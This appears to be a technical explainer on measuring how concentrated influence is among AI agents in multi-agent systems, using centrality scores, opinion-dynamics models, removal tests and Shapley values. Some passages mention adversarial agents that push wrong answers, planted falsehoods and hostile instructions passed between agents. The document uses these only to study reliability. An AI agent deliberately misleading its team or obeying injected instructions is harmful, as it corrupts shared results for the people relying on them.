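# Influence concentration in networks of AI agents: how it is measured and what it means for reliability

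## What it means for influence to be concentrated among AI agents

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that exchange messages while they work. An agent here is a large language model that runs in a loop. It reads its instructions and the record of what has happened so far, chooses a next step (often a call to a tool such as a web search or a code interpreter), reads the result and repeats. An agent differs from a fixed pipeline of language-model calls because it can choose its next step, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide for organisations that deploy these systems.

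Influence concentration is the degree to which a few agents determine most of what a group concludes or does. It matters for reliability because a group can fail in ways a lone agent cannot. Other agents can build on an ordinary member's mistake, a member the rest depend on can break down or fall under an attacker's control, or one agent's harmful action can spread to its neighbours. It is not obvious whether concentration makes these failures worse, and the answer may differ for each.

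### Teams and their shapes

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of planner, executor and reviewer agents that all serve one goal. A larger team of this kind, built for software development, could have a planner, three coders and a reviewer. The planner splits a requested feature into parts, each coder writes one part, and the reviewer runs the tests and either accepts the result or sends it back.

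To draw such a team, make each agent a point and put an arrow wherever one agent can send messages to another. The drawing is the communication graph, and its shape is the topology. Experimenters use a handful of standard shapes:

- In a chain, the planner writes to the first coder, who writes to the second, and so on down to the reviewer.
- In a star, every message passes through one agent, the hub. If the planner is the hub, two coders who need to agree on a data format must do it through the planner.
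- In a tree, messages pass up and down a hierarchy. The planner might deal with the reviewer and a lead coder, and the lead coder with the other two coders.
- In a fully connected team, anyone can write to anyone.

With five agents and two-way links, the shapes differ as follows.

| Topology | Links | Most steps between two agents | Agents whose loss splits the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 4 | 4 | the three in the middle |
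| Star | 4 | 2 | the hub |
| Tree (as above) | 4 | 3 | the planner and the lead coder |
| Fully connected | 10 | 1 | none |

All four structures exist in published software. *Topological Structure Learning Should Be A Research Priority for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives MetaGPT as an example of a chain, CAMEL of a star, AutoGen of a tree and GPTSwarm of a fully connected graph.

Papers use the word "chain" for different kinds of network. In *Topology Matters* (2025), a study of how private information leaks between agents, a chain is a line in which each agent is connected only to its neighbours. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), each agent in a chain sees the answers of everyone before it, so the last agent sees all the others' answers and the first sees none. *COOP²* (2026) also uses the word for agents that speak in turn and broadcast to all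 who follow. A finding about chains in one of these papers may therefore not hold for chains in another.

Agents can also influence each other through shared files. *When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) logged 1,902 runs of coding teams and included both agents and shared files as points in its graph, because one agent can write a file once and all the others can read it. In one task, the agents had to piece together a specification from parts divided among them. Teams of eight that could choose how to coordinate used about 10,500 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per run on direct messages, compared with 1,700 when they were required to coordinate through files. A graph of the messages alone would have made it look as if the teams had nearly stopped communicating, when they were coordinating through files instead.

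### Influence, and four things that resemble it

An agent's influence is how much the group's outcome would change if that agent's contribution changed. This is a counterfactual comparison between the actual run and one in which, say, the planner wrote something else and every agent downstream reacted to it. *Counterfactual-based Agent Influence Ranker for Agentic AI Workflows* (Giloni, Picardi and colleagues, 2025) replaces one agent's output with a very different but still valid one, lets the rest of the workflow run, and measures how much the final output and the sequence of agents change.

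The definition does not specify which outcome to measure or what to substitute for the agent's contribution. A coder who renames every variable greatly influences the program's text but not whether it passes its tests. Choosing an outcome is usually easy for a team with a shared goal. It is harder for what Lee and colleagues call an agent society, where each member pursues its own objective and the group has no single shared result. The substitute can be silence, a sensible alternative, or a falsehood. If every sensible alternative to a planner's instructions leads to the same working program, the planner has little influence on success when measured against those alternatives, but it could still ruin the run with one false instruction.

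An agent's influence share is its influence divided by the total influence of all the agents. Five equally influential agents have shares of 0.2 each. If one of them, a planner, has 0.6 and the other four have 0.1 each, influence is much more concentrated, though the number of agents is the same.

Measuring influence this way requires re-running part of the work for every agent. Counting something visible in the logs takes much less computation. The visible quantities are activity, attention, position and authority, but each can differ from influence.

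An agent's activity is how much it writes. Suppose the reviewer in the software team sends forty of the sixty messages, nearly all of them requests for progress, and the coders reply to each and carry on as before. The planner sends one message, at the start, telling the coders to store all prices in whole cents. The planner is less active but has more influence, because changing its message would change every module, while deleting all forty of the reviewer's messages would leave the program the same.

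In the eight-agent teams that Destefanis and Aste logged on the specification task, the four agents that held no part of the specification sent 62% of all messages. They sent 13.7 each per run, against 8.4 for the agents that held a part, because they had to ask the others for everything. Message counts are not enough to establish whether these four agents were influential. Some may have been, for instance by carrying facts between others, but Destefanis and Aste did not measure influence. Frequent discussion also doesn't guarantee an effect. When an eight-step calculation was split among eight agents, one step each, all ten runs failed on whether to round at every step or once at the end, even though the agents had discussed rounding in every run. They never agreed on it.

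Attention is how much others respond to an agent. The best test of whether attention brings influence comes from Moltbook, a social platform on which only AI agents post. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) took cases where one agent had commented on another's post and compared the commenter's own posts before and after (for example, twenty posts each side). If the post had influenced the commenter, the later posts should have resembled it more. On average they did not. The changes in similarity centred on zero and were much like those for randomly chosen posts that the agent had not commented on. The paper calls this "interaction without influence". Because the test compares the overall content and style of posts, it would miss an agent that picked up one fact or changed one decision. Still, it shows that receiving many replies is poor evidence of having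 influenced anyone. The paper later ranks agents with PageRank, a score that rises when well-connected agents comment on an agent's posts, and calls the result influence, but in this report's terms the score measures attention.

Position is where an agent sits in the communication graph, and it can be measured in several ways. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), another study of Moltbook, ranks agents separately by in-degree (how many agents direct interactions at a given agent), out-degree (how many agents it directs interactions at) and betweenness (how often it lies on the shortest path between two others).

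To test how well an agent's position predicts its influence, Giloni and colleagues built thirty small workflows. They compared two position scores, one of them betweenness, with a reference ranking from a statistical model trained on the workflows' recorded runs. In the ten workflows organised as stars, both scores identified the same most influential agent as the reference every time. In ten others, the first agent only chose which of several fixed chains would run. Both scores missed the reference's top agent in all ten of these, while the counterfactual method found it in 93% of cases. The reference is an estimate, so these results measure agreement with a model rather than with the agents' true influence. They still suggest that position is a fair guide to the most influential agent in a star but is unreliable in other layouts.

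Authority is a role that someone assigns. Destefanis and Aste assigned it in some of their teams by telling one agent, in its instructions, that it was the coordinator, but no hub formed. In eight-agent teams on the specification task, a statistical filter for channels carrying an outsized share of an agent's traffic kept none of the 1,170 channels. Naming a coordinator did not reliably improve success either.

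A leader can also emerge without being assigned, though this rarely happens. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) describes a team of five agents, with no assigned roles, that had to locate the source of a groundwater contamination. One agent split up the work, set rules and settled disputes for five hours, and wrote 31 of the 56 instructions addressed to a named teammate. A single agent gave most of these instructions throughout in only five of the 149 runs that had at least eight of them. Even this case does not demonstrate influence, since the team's final score ranked fourth among ten runs of the same size and nobody re-ran the task with the leader's instructions altered.

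Nearly all these measures predate research on AI agents. Sociologists devised the position scores to study friendships and organisations, and economists devised the common indices of concentration to study markets and incomes. Applying them to agents is natural. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) interprets early work on agent platforms as showing the same very uneven activity and central actors as human platforms. But sociologists infer influence from contact partly because people adapt to those they deal with, and the Moltbook agents seem to have adapted very little.

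### Reliability, perturbation and brittleness

A system can succeed often and still be unreliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four parts: consistency (whether the same task gives the same result twice), robustness (whether performance holds up when conditions change), predictability (whether stated confidence matches actual success) and safety (how bad the failures are).

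Consistency shows why an average is not enough. For a task on which an agent succeeds with frequency *p*, the consistency score is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, because nobody can predict the result of its next run.

Robustness matters most for influence. A perturbation is a deliberate or accidental disturbance, such as a wrong or lost message, or a missing or hostile agent. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing the success rate under a perturbation by the success rate without it, capping the ratio at 1. They apply this to failing tools, altered data formats and reworded instructions, but not to attacks. The same ratio can be used for a whole team and for hostile agents. Suppose the software team completes 80 of 100 tasks when undisturbed. If one coder's message is lost, it completes 76,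 a ratio of 0.95. If the planner sends one false message, it completes 20, a ratio of 0.25. Brittleness means a large loss of performance after a small perturbation, so the team is brittle to the false message but robust to the lost one. Whether a team is brittle or robust therefore depends on the particular perturbation and where it occurs.

The usual protection is redundancy: more than one agent or path that supplies the same information or the same check.

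### The five-agent star and two opposed expectations

The simplest case to study is a star of five agents, in which one hub has a two-way link to each of the other four. Of the ten possible pairs of agents, four consist of the hub and a neighbour. The agents in the other six pairs can communicate only through the hub. If an outer agent is removed, the remaining four can still work together, but without the hub no two agents can communicate.

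The shape of the network does not determine each agent's share of influence. A hub that plans the work and decides what to keep may well have a share of 0.6. A hub that only forwards what the other agents write may have a smaller share than any of them, if the test replaces its messages with sensible alternatives. Such a hub could still do great harm by forwarding something false.

A hub may make a group of agents safer because it sees everything and can stop errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) supports this for hubs that check the agents' work. The paper compares ways of organising agents across 260 configurations and estimates from the logs how much extra work coordination failures caused. By this estimate, errors were amplified 17.2-fold among agents working separately but only 4.4-fold under an orchestrator, a hub that hands out tasks and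 examines the results. The gap is much smaller when measured by failed tasks, with multi-agent systems having error rates only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. The "separate" agents also sent their work to a central agent, which joined the pieces without comparing them. Because both arrangements had a centre, the comparison doesn't show that a star structure is safer unless its hub also checks and directs the work.

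The opposite view is that a hub is a single point of failure. Reid and colleagues argue that an orchestrator's weaknesses become bottlenecks for the whole system. If it divides the task badly or picks the wrong specialist, the work of every downstream agent suffers, and the specialists generally cannot see enough of the task to notice. They infer this from the system's structure and report no experiment testing it. They also observe that language-model agents tend to accept another agent's flawed output as sound. If hubs do this too, a central check may not provide the expected safety.

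Both expectations arise because everything in the star goes through one agent. A coder's error has to pass the hub before it reaches the other coders, so the group has one chance to stop it. If the hub itself makes an error, it reaches four agents at once, with no agent in between to intercept it. Which expectation holds should depend on where errors begin, how often the hub catches the ones it receives, and whether the outer agents can check the hub.

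## Estimating how much each agent influences the outcome

An analyst has to estimate the hub's share of influence in a five-agent star because the network's shape alone does not determine it. The analyst can use the communication graph, a record of how the agents' opinions changed as they talked, or reruns of the task with an agent removed or replaced. Using the graph takes the fewest resources. Reruns come closest to the definition of influence because they produce the alternative outcome, so the analyst does not have to infer it.

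### Centrality scores from the communication graph

A centrality score needs only the list of agents and links, sometimes with the number of messages on each link. It gives one number per agent, and dividing each number by the total turns the scores into shares. Four scores are common:

- Degree is the number of links an agent has.
- Betweenness adds up, over every pair of other agents, the fraction of their shortest routes that pass through the agent.
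- Eigenvector centrality gives more credit for a link to a well-connected agent. Each agent's score is proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores.
- PageRank, originally a way to rank web pages, divides each agent's score equally among the agents it points to and adds a small fixed amount for everyone.

The PageRank of agent v in a group of n is

PR(v) = (1 − d)/n + d × Σ PR(u)/k(u)

The sum runs over every agent u with an arrow to v, and k(u) is the number of arrows that leave u. The constant d sets how much of the score comes from links. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* sets d to 0.85, the usual value.

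Here are the four scores for the five-agent star with two-way links:

| Score | Hub | Each outer agent | Hub's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Betweenness | 6 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Eigenvector centrality (relative size) | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| PageRank | 0.476 | 0.131 | 0.48 |

All four centrality measures rank the hub first, but its share ranges from a third to 100%. The graph is the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the formulas. A ranking by centrality may be informative, but there is little reason to treat the shares as amounts of influence.

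PageRank scores also depend on the direction of the arrows. In the Moltbook graph, arrows run from commenter to author, so PageRank measures attention. If arrows instead run from the sender of a message to its receiver, PageRank favours the receivers. In a chain from planner to coder to reviewer, the reviewer would rank highest, even though the planner's message shapes everything that follows. To estimate influence in such a graph, an analyst has to reverse the arrows before running PageRank.

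All these scores typically err by counting an agent's opportunity to influence the outcome as actual influence. This is probably why the position scores failed in Giloni and colleagues' test when the first agent only chose a route.

### A graph built from access permissions

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) builds a graph from the agents' access permissions, which can be done before the agents exchange any messages. It starts from least privilege, the security rule that a program should hold only the permissions its task requires. Parisel argues that this rule is not enough for agents, because permissions that are harmless individually can be dangerous in combination when one agent's output becomes another's input.

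An arrow can run from one agent to another only if the first can write to a resource that the second can read, or if the two can message each other directly. Parisel treats direct channels as two-way, because an agent that only delegates a task still reads the reply, which could contain hostile instructions.

The pair's permissions must also span a large enough part of the organisation. Parisel arranges the organisation's resources in a tree and defines the distance between two of them as 2^−(2D+1), where D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both. For sensitive resources, he multiplies the distance by a factor between 1 and 2. For agents that interact through a shared resource, the score is the largest distance between any resource the first can write to and any resource the second can read. The arrow appears if the score reaches a threshold the organisation chooses.

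In Parisel's worked example, one agent can write wire transfers in the finance department and another can read release manifests in engineering. The two agents share a queue. The lowest branch containing both departments is at depth 1, which gives a distance of 1/8. Multiplying this by the sensitivity factor of 1.75 gives 0.21875, which equals the example's threshold, so the arrow appears.

Parisel describes the score as a measure of risk in the configuration, not evidence that data flowed or that one agent commanded another. The graph can therefore contain many arrows where no influence ever occurs. It can also lack arrows where influence is strong. In the same example, one agent decides whether another agent's request goes through. Because the decision and the requested item sit in the same department, the score is only 0.014, and no arrow runs from the first agent to the second. Parisel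 records the power to approve in a separate relation, but centrality computed from the arrows alone would leave it out. The graph is useful for auditing what agents could do to each other through shared resources, which a graph of messages would miss, but it can't show what share of the influence each agent has.

### Shares from changing opinions

Suppose the five agents have to choose among several possible answers, and each reports after every round how probable it considers each one. The reports show who moved, how far and in whose direction. The Friedkin-Johnsen model, which Friedkin and Johnsen published in 1990 to describe how people's opinions change in groups, turns such a record into influence shares. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, apply it to language models in this form:

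bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)

- bᵢ(t) is agent i's opinion in round t, a list of probabilities with one entry for each possible answer.
- sᵢ is the agent's original opinion, before it has read any messages.
- γᵢ is its stubbornness, the weight between 0 and 1 that it always keeps on the original opinion.
- αᵢ, also between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the remaining weight that it gives to its own current opinion.
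- wᵢⱼ is the fraction of its attention to others that goes to neighbour j. These fractions add up to 1 for each agent.

For example, suppose an agent with stubbornness 0.2 and an α of 0.5 originally gave answer A a probability of 0.9 and now gives it 0.7. If the weighted average of its neighbours' probabilities for A is 0.2, the agent's next probability is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.54.

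For all the agents at once, this equation becomes B(t+1) = ΓS + HB(t). B holds the current opinions and S the original ones, with one row per agent. Γ is a diagonal matrix of the stubbornness values. H contains all the weight that agents place on current opinions, and equals (I − Γ)(A + (I − A)W), where A is a diagonal matrix of the α values, W holds the weights wᵢⱼ and I is the identity matrix.

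When opinions stop changing, B(t+1) and B(t) are the same matrix, B*. The equation becomes B* = ΓS + HB*, and solving it gives

B* = MS, where M = (I − H)⁻¹Γ

The entry mᵢⱼ is the weight of agent j's original opinion in agent i's final opinion, and each row of M adds up to 1. If the group's result is the average of the final opinions, agent j's influence share is the average of column j, which is how *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle and colleagues, 2026) defines influence. If only one agent delivers the answer, the shares are the entries in that agent's row. Within the model, agent j's share measures how far the group's result would move if agent j had started with a different opinion and all the weights had stayed the same.

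#### The five-agent star without stubbornness

If no agent is stubborn, Γ is zero and I − H has no inverse, so the formula for M breaks down. What remains is the older DeGroot model of 1974, in which each agent repeatedly takes a weighted average of the current opinions. Let pᵢⱼ be the weight that agent i gives agent j, including the weight it gives itself. In a connected group whose members all keep some weight on themselves and give some to others, everyone ends up with the same opinion, and the influence shares π satisfy

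πⱼ = Σᵢ πᵢpᵢⱼ

with a total of 1. In the language of matrices, the shares are the left eigenvector of the weight matrix for the eigenvalue 1. An agent is influential if influential agents listen to it. PageRank follows the same logic but assumes that attention divides equally along the links.

Suppose each of the four outer agents in the star gives a weight of 0.5 to itself and 0.5 to the hub. If h is the hub's share of the influence and x is each outer agent's share, then h + 4x = 1.

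If the hub weights all five agents at 0.2, its share h and each other agent's share x satisfy h = 0.2h + 4 × 0.5x, so x = 0.4h. The hub's share is then 0.385 and the others have 0.154 each. If the hub instead gives itself a weight of 0.8 and each of the others 0.05, then h = 0.8h + 4 × 0.5x, so x = 0.1h. The hub's share is then 0.714 and the others have 0.071 each. The hub's share nearly doubles because it gives the other agents less weight, although the communication graph and every centrality score computed from its links stay the same.

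Abedini and colleagues derive the general formula for such a star. The hub's share is (1 − α_outer) / [(1 − α_outer) + (1 − α_hub)], where α is the weight an agent keeps for itself. The share doesn't depend on the number of outer agents. If the hub keeps 0.2 and each outer agent keeps 0.5, the hub's share is 0.385 whether it has four neighbours or forty.

#### Adding stubbornness

Stubbornness can change the shares just as much. In the next table, the hub always divides its non-stubborn weight equally among the five agents, and each outer agent divides its non-stubborn weight equally between itself and the hub.

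| Stubbornness | Hub's share | Outer agents' shares |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.385 | 0.154 each |
| 0.2 for everyone | 0.355 | 0.161 each |
| 0.8 for the hub, 0.2 for the others | 0.688 | 0.078 each |
| 0.8 for one outer agent, 0.2 for the others | 0.248 | 0.354 for the stubborn one, 0.133 for each of the rest |

In the last row, an agent at the edge of the star has more influence than the hub. It can reach the other edge agents only through the hub, but it barely changes its view while all the other agents change theirs.

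### Fitting the model to language models

Logs don't show the weights, so researchers infer them from recorded discussions. Abedini and colleagues had groups of four, six or eight agents answer multiple-choice questions, 100 from a test of common sense and 100 about which software tool suits a request. The agents first answered alone and then exchanged ordinary written arguments for ten rounds, reporting their probabilities each time. They never saw the model's equation. An optimisation routine searched for the values of γ, α and w that minimised the squared difference between the opinions the model predicted and those the agents reported.

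The model fit the opinions well. R², the fraction of the variation in opinions that it reproduces, ranged from 0.851 to 0.982 across six language models and both sets of questions. The fit was among the best for Gemini 3 Flash and was worst for Ministral-3-14B, the smallest language model. When the researchers fitted the parameters only on the rounds up to the seventh and predicted the last three, R² ranged from 0.766 to 0.968. Opinions usually settle within ten rounds, so part of this accuracy may come from opinions that had already stopped changing. The groups also included an agent instructed to defend a wrong answer throughout, and a steady pull in one direction may be easier to fit than an ordinary discussion.

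Bause and colleagues tested the model without such an attacker. Five agents, all connected, discussed questions for five rounds. The experiments covered three language models and three sets of questions, and many of the agents had roles such as doctor, mathematician or careless student. Predicted and reported probabilities typically differed by about 0.04 (a mean squared error of about 0.002).

The fitted parameters varied greatly from question to question. An agent therefore has a different influence share on each question, and a share measured on one can't be reused for another. An average over many questions can hide that a different agent dominates each time.

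The estimated shares can also be wrong when the fit is excellent. If two neighbours hold the same opinion in every round, the record shows how much weight an agent gives them together but not how that weight divides between them, so their individual shares would be close to arbitrary. This must happen frequently, because copies of one language model often agree.

Using the equilibrium causes another problem. Bause and colleagues found that their agents consistently agreed by the last round, which they note is unexpected in this model unless stubbornness is very low or absent. But when stubbornness is very low, the model can take hundreds of rounds to reach equilibrium. Take the star whose hub weights all agents equally, and let one outer agent have stubbornness 0.01 and the other agents 0.001. The more stubborn agent has a share of 0.64 at equilibrium, but only about 0.16 after five rounds,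 when a real discussion would end. A tiny error in estimating stubbornness could therefore change the equilibrium shares greatly without visibly affecting the model's fit to the recorded discussion.

The remedy is to compute the shares for the number of rounds that took place. After R rounds, the matrix of weights is Hᴿ + (I + H + … + Hᴿ⁻¹)Γ, and the average of each column is the corresponding agent's share. This formula also works when no agent is stubborn.

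The model applies to fewer tasks than the other methods because it requires agents to choose from a fixed list of answers and report their probabilities honestly and consistently. Agents writing software together produce nothing in this format unless someone asks them to vote on design decisions.

### Removing or replacing one agent

A removal test requires a system that can be rerun and a way to score its results. The evaluator runs the full team, runs it again without agent i, and subtracts the second score from the first. If a team succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks with its analyst agent and 50 without it, that agent's estimated influence is 40 percentage points.

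Removing an agent from a run can mean several things. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes replaying the original run up to the agent's first turn, then having the other agents write new messages while the removed agent produces either nothing or the output of a fixed reference model. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. The choice of substitute matters most for a hub. If the hub of a star network produces no output, the test measures the value of the connections it provides as well as its judgement. Replacing it with an agent that only forwards messages preserves those connections, so the test measures the value of the hub's judgement alone.

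The same team can succeed on one run and fail on the next by chance, and after an agent is removed, every later message may differ for reasons unrelated to its absence. When success rates are near one half, it takes about 200 runs with the agent and 200 without to estimate the difference in success rates with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

Removal tests also undervalue redundant agents, and more runs don't fix this. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives an extreme example in which three agents each produce the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one of them leaves the score at 14, so all three get zero credit. When agents depend on each other, they get too much credit instead. If neither a planner nor a coder can achieve anything alone, removing either one reduces the score to zero,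 so each gets credit for the whole score.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, solves this problem by testing each agent in every possible company. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time in a random order, and that each receives the change in the score at the moment it joins. An agent's Shapley value is the average of what it receives over all orders. As a formula,

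φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

S is a group of agents (a coalition) that doesn't include i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the score it achieves. The sum runs over all such coalitions. The fraction is the probability that exactly the agents in S have joined before i.

Yang and colleagues use a team of a planner, a database agent that runs queries and an analyst that interprets the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coalitions solve this many tasks out of 100:

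| Agents present | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Planner | 0 |
| Database agent | 20 |
| Analyst | 10 |
| Planner and database agent | 50 |
| Planner and analyst | 10 |
| Database agent and analyst | 60 |
| All three | 90 |

If the planner joins first, it adds nothing. If it joins second, it adds 30 after the database agent but nothing after the analyst. If it joins last, it adds 30. The planner adds 30 in three of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value is 15. The same calculation gives the database agent 50 and the analyst 25. The three values add up to the full team's score of 90. Removal tests would give the planner 30, the database agent 80 and the analyst 40, for a total of 150, well above the team's score. For the three identical agents, the Shapley value gives each a third of the 14 points.

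Calculating the Shapley value exactly requires running every coalition of agents. A team of *n* agents has 2ⁿ coalitions, which is 8 for three agents and 1,024 for ten. Repeating each run ten times to reduce noise would take 10,240 runs for ten agents. Randomly sampling the orders in which agents join reduces the number of runs but adds another source of error. Uncertainty about what should stand in for an absent agent also affects the Shapley value. This problem is worse in small coalitions, where the agents may be working in conditions that never arise in practice.

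### The Semantic Shapley Value from a single run

Jiang and colleagues try to avoid reruns altogether. Their Semantic Shapley Value uses the record of one run and a scoring scheme that awards points for particular items in the output. A language model reads the record, finds each item that earned points and traces it back through the messages that led to it. This produces a logical statement about which agents were sufficient to produce the item, and the method computes Shapley values from these statements.

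One example is a medical team. Agent A extracts signs and symptoms from a patient's record. Agent B infers a diagnosis from them and notes that the patient's low weight calls for a smaller dose. Agent C reaches the same diagnosis directly from the record, and agent D writes the prescription. The diagnosis is worth 10 points and the prescription 20.

The diagnosis needs either C or both A and B. If these three agents join in a random order, C supplies the diagnosis unless A and B both join before it, which happens in a third of orders. So C gets two thirds of the 10 points, or 6.67, and A and B get 1.67 each. The prescription needs the diagnosis, the dose and D. Since the dose already requires A and B, and these two can also supply the diagnosis, C adds nothing to the prescription. A, B and D share its 20 points equally. The totals are 8.33 each for A and B and 6.67 each for C and D.

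Jiang and colleagues checked the method against exact Shapley values on 50 medical questions. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Method | Agreement with exact ranking | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 1.000 | 95.9 |
| Semantic Shapley Value | 0.814 | 13.7 |
| Removal of one agent | 0.575 | 54.8 |
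| A language model that divides the credit directly | 0.479 | 13.7 |

With four agents, the agreement of the Semantic Shapley Value fell to 0.665, while the number of calls stayed at about 14, compared with 207 for the exact calculation. The setting was also favourable, because the agents worked on separate parts of each question without interacting, and under those conditions the semantic and ordinary Shapley values should coincide. The comparison excluded items on which the language model judge gave contradictory results across repeated runs. This happened for at least one coalition in 22% of a sample of 206 items.

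Other tests covered teams whose agents did interact. In one, the researchers took 160 links that the method had found between a statement and its sources, deleted the sources and had the agent write its message again. The statement appeared in 96% of replays before the deletion and 2% after it. This is good evidence that the links the method finds are real, but the test can't reveal links the method missed.

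The method sometimes misses links. In one medical case, agents A and B both identified a skin disease, cutaneous leishmaniasis, and either answer would have earned the points. The method credited only A, because the language model judged B's wording too definite for an item that asked for a possible diagnosis. Such errors undermine the method when agents duplicate each other's work, which is where it should have the greatest advantage over removal tests.

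Jiang and colleagues also tested whether Semantic Shapley Values predict which agents do the most damage when they go wrong. They planted false statements in each agent's output in four kinds of workflow and recorded how far the score dropped. The rank correlation between the drops and the values averaged 0.87 for medium and strong falsehoods and 0.61 for weak ones. Exceptions included agents that did little of the visible work but had enough control over the workflow to make it fail when they were corrupted. A record of one successful run shows little of such an agent's influence, which lies largely in what the agent could have done differently.

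### Contribution to success is not influence

The Shapley value normally divides a score among the agents, so it measures how much each one contributes to success. Influence is the size of the change an agent makes, for better or worse, so it differs most from the Shapley value when an agent does harm.

Suppose two competent agents solve 80 of 100 tasks, whether they work alone or together. A third agent solves none by itself, but argues for wrong answers so persuasively that any team containing it and at least one competent agent solves only 20. When the third agent joins first, it changes nothing. When it joins second or third, the team solves 60 fewer tasks. Its Shapley value is therefore −40, and the competent agents have 30 each, for a total of 20. The third agent contributes the least but still has a great deal of influence, since adding it to a team with a competent agent changes the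 outcome of most tasks.

Yang and colleagues want negative values because they aim to train agents, and a harmful agent should receive a penalty. They also divide each value by the team's score to get a credit ratio. In this example, the ratios are 1.5, 1.5 and −2. Although these add up to 1, they are not influence shares, so a concentration score computed from them would be meaningless.

Dropping the minus signs doesn't fix this, because an agent that rescues 30 tasks and ruins 30 others still has a net contribution of zero, though it decides the outcome of 60. A better approach is to count how often the final answer changes in reruns where the agent is absent or altered, whether for better or worse, instead of comparing scores. The Friedkin-Johnsen shares already work like this, since they measure how far an agent pulled the group regardless of whether it was right.

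A count of changed answers needs a correction for chance. If two undisturbed runs of the same team give different answers on 15 of 100 tasks, and removing an agent changes the answers on 20, only about 5 of those changes are evidence of the agent's influence.

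## Turning individual shares into a concentration score

An analyst can easily read five influence shares one by one, but comparing a hundred teams, or one team before and after a redesign, requires a single score for each team or version. Analysts use several such scores, which can rank the same two teams differently.

The two stars without stubbornness are good test cases because they have the same communication graph. The equal-weight hub, which gives all five agents the same weight, has an influence share of 0.385, and each outer agent has 0.154. The self-weighting hub, which gives itself a weight of 0.8, has a share of 0.714, and each outer agent has 0.071.

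### Five scores and what each one misses

In these formulas, n is the number of agents and sᵢ is agent i's share.

The top-k share adds up the k largest shares:

Cₖ = s₍₁₎ + s₍₂₎ + … + s₍ₖ₎

The top-k share, which is the combined share of the k most influential agents, is the easiest score to explain, but it ignores how influence divides within the top k and among the rest. A team with shares of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has a top-2 share of 0.7. A team with shares of 0.35, 0.35, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has the same score, although it has two leading agents instead of one.

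The Gini coefficient compares every agent with every other:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |sᵢ − sⱼ| / 2n

*Bittensor Protocol* (2025), a study of a decentralised AI network, gives the general form of the Gini for any resource, which divides by 2n² times the mean. The mean share is always 1/n, so the two forms agree. When one agent has a larger share than the others and the others are equal, as in both stars, the Gini is the leader's share minus 1/n. For the equal-weight hub, that is 0.385 − 0.2 = 0.185. The Gini measures inequality but doesn't show how many agents there are, since it is 0 for two equally influential agents and also for a hundred.

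The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared shares:

H = Σᵢ sᵢ²

The equal-weight star scores 0.385² + 4 × 0.154² = 0.243. H is the probability that two units of influence drawn at random belong to the same agent. Unlike the Gini, it is linked to accuracy, because it determines how far independent errors cancel when a group averages its opinions. Its weakness is that large shares dominate the total. In the self-weighting star, the hub contributes 0.510 of the 0.531 total, so H would barely change if influence moved among the outer agents.

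The Herfindahl index also depends on group size, so thresholds from economics don't work for small teams. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, on mergers, a market is highly concentrated if its index exceeds 1,800 out of 10,000, or 0.18 on the scale used here. Five agents with equal shares score 0.2, so they would count as highly concentrated.

The effective number of agents is the inverse of the Herfindahl index:

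N_eff = 1/H

Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera introduced this measure in 1979 to count political parties. Trinity College Dublin explains in its guide to the measure that a score of 4.14 means a party system is as fragmented as one with 4.14 parties of equal size, and warns against treating the score as the actual number of parties. The effective number of agents is also easy to misread. In the self-weighting star it is 1.88, which suggests two agents of similar influence, although the hub has 71% of the influence and no other agent has more than 7%. The effective number is therefore best read together with the largest share.

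Freeman centralization starts from the communication graph instead of the shares. Freeman (1978), in *Centrality in Social Networks*, proposed taking any centrality score c, adding up the gaps between the most central agent and each of the others, and dividing by the largest total that a graph of that size allows:

C = Σᵢ (c_max − cᵢ) / max Σᵢ (c_max − cᵢ)

If degree is the centrality score, the denominator is (n − 1)(n − 2), and only in a star does the sum of differences reach it. In a five-agent star, the hub has four links and each outer agent has one, so the four differences of 3 add up to 12. The denominator is also 4 × 3 = 12, so the score is 1.

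| Score | Equal-weight hub | Self-weighting hub | Possible range for five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 share | 0.385 | 0.714 | 0.2 to 1 |
| Top-2 share | 0.538 | 0.786 | 0.4 to 1 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.185 | 0.514 | 0 to 0.8 |
| Herfindahl index | 0.243 | 0.531 | 0.2 to 1 |
| Effective number of agents | 4.12 | 1.88 | 1 to 5 |
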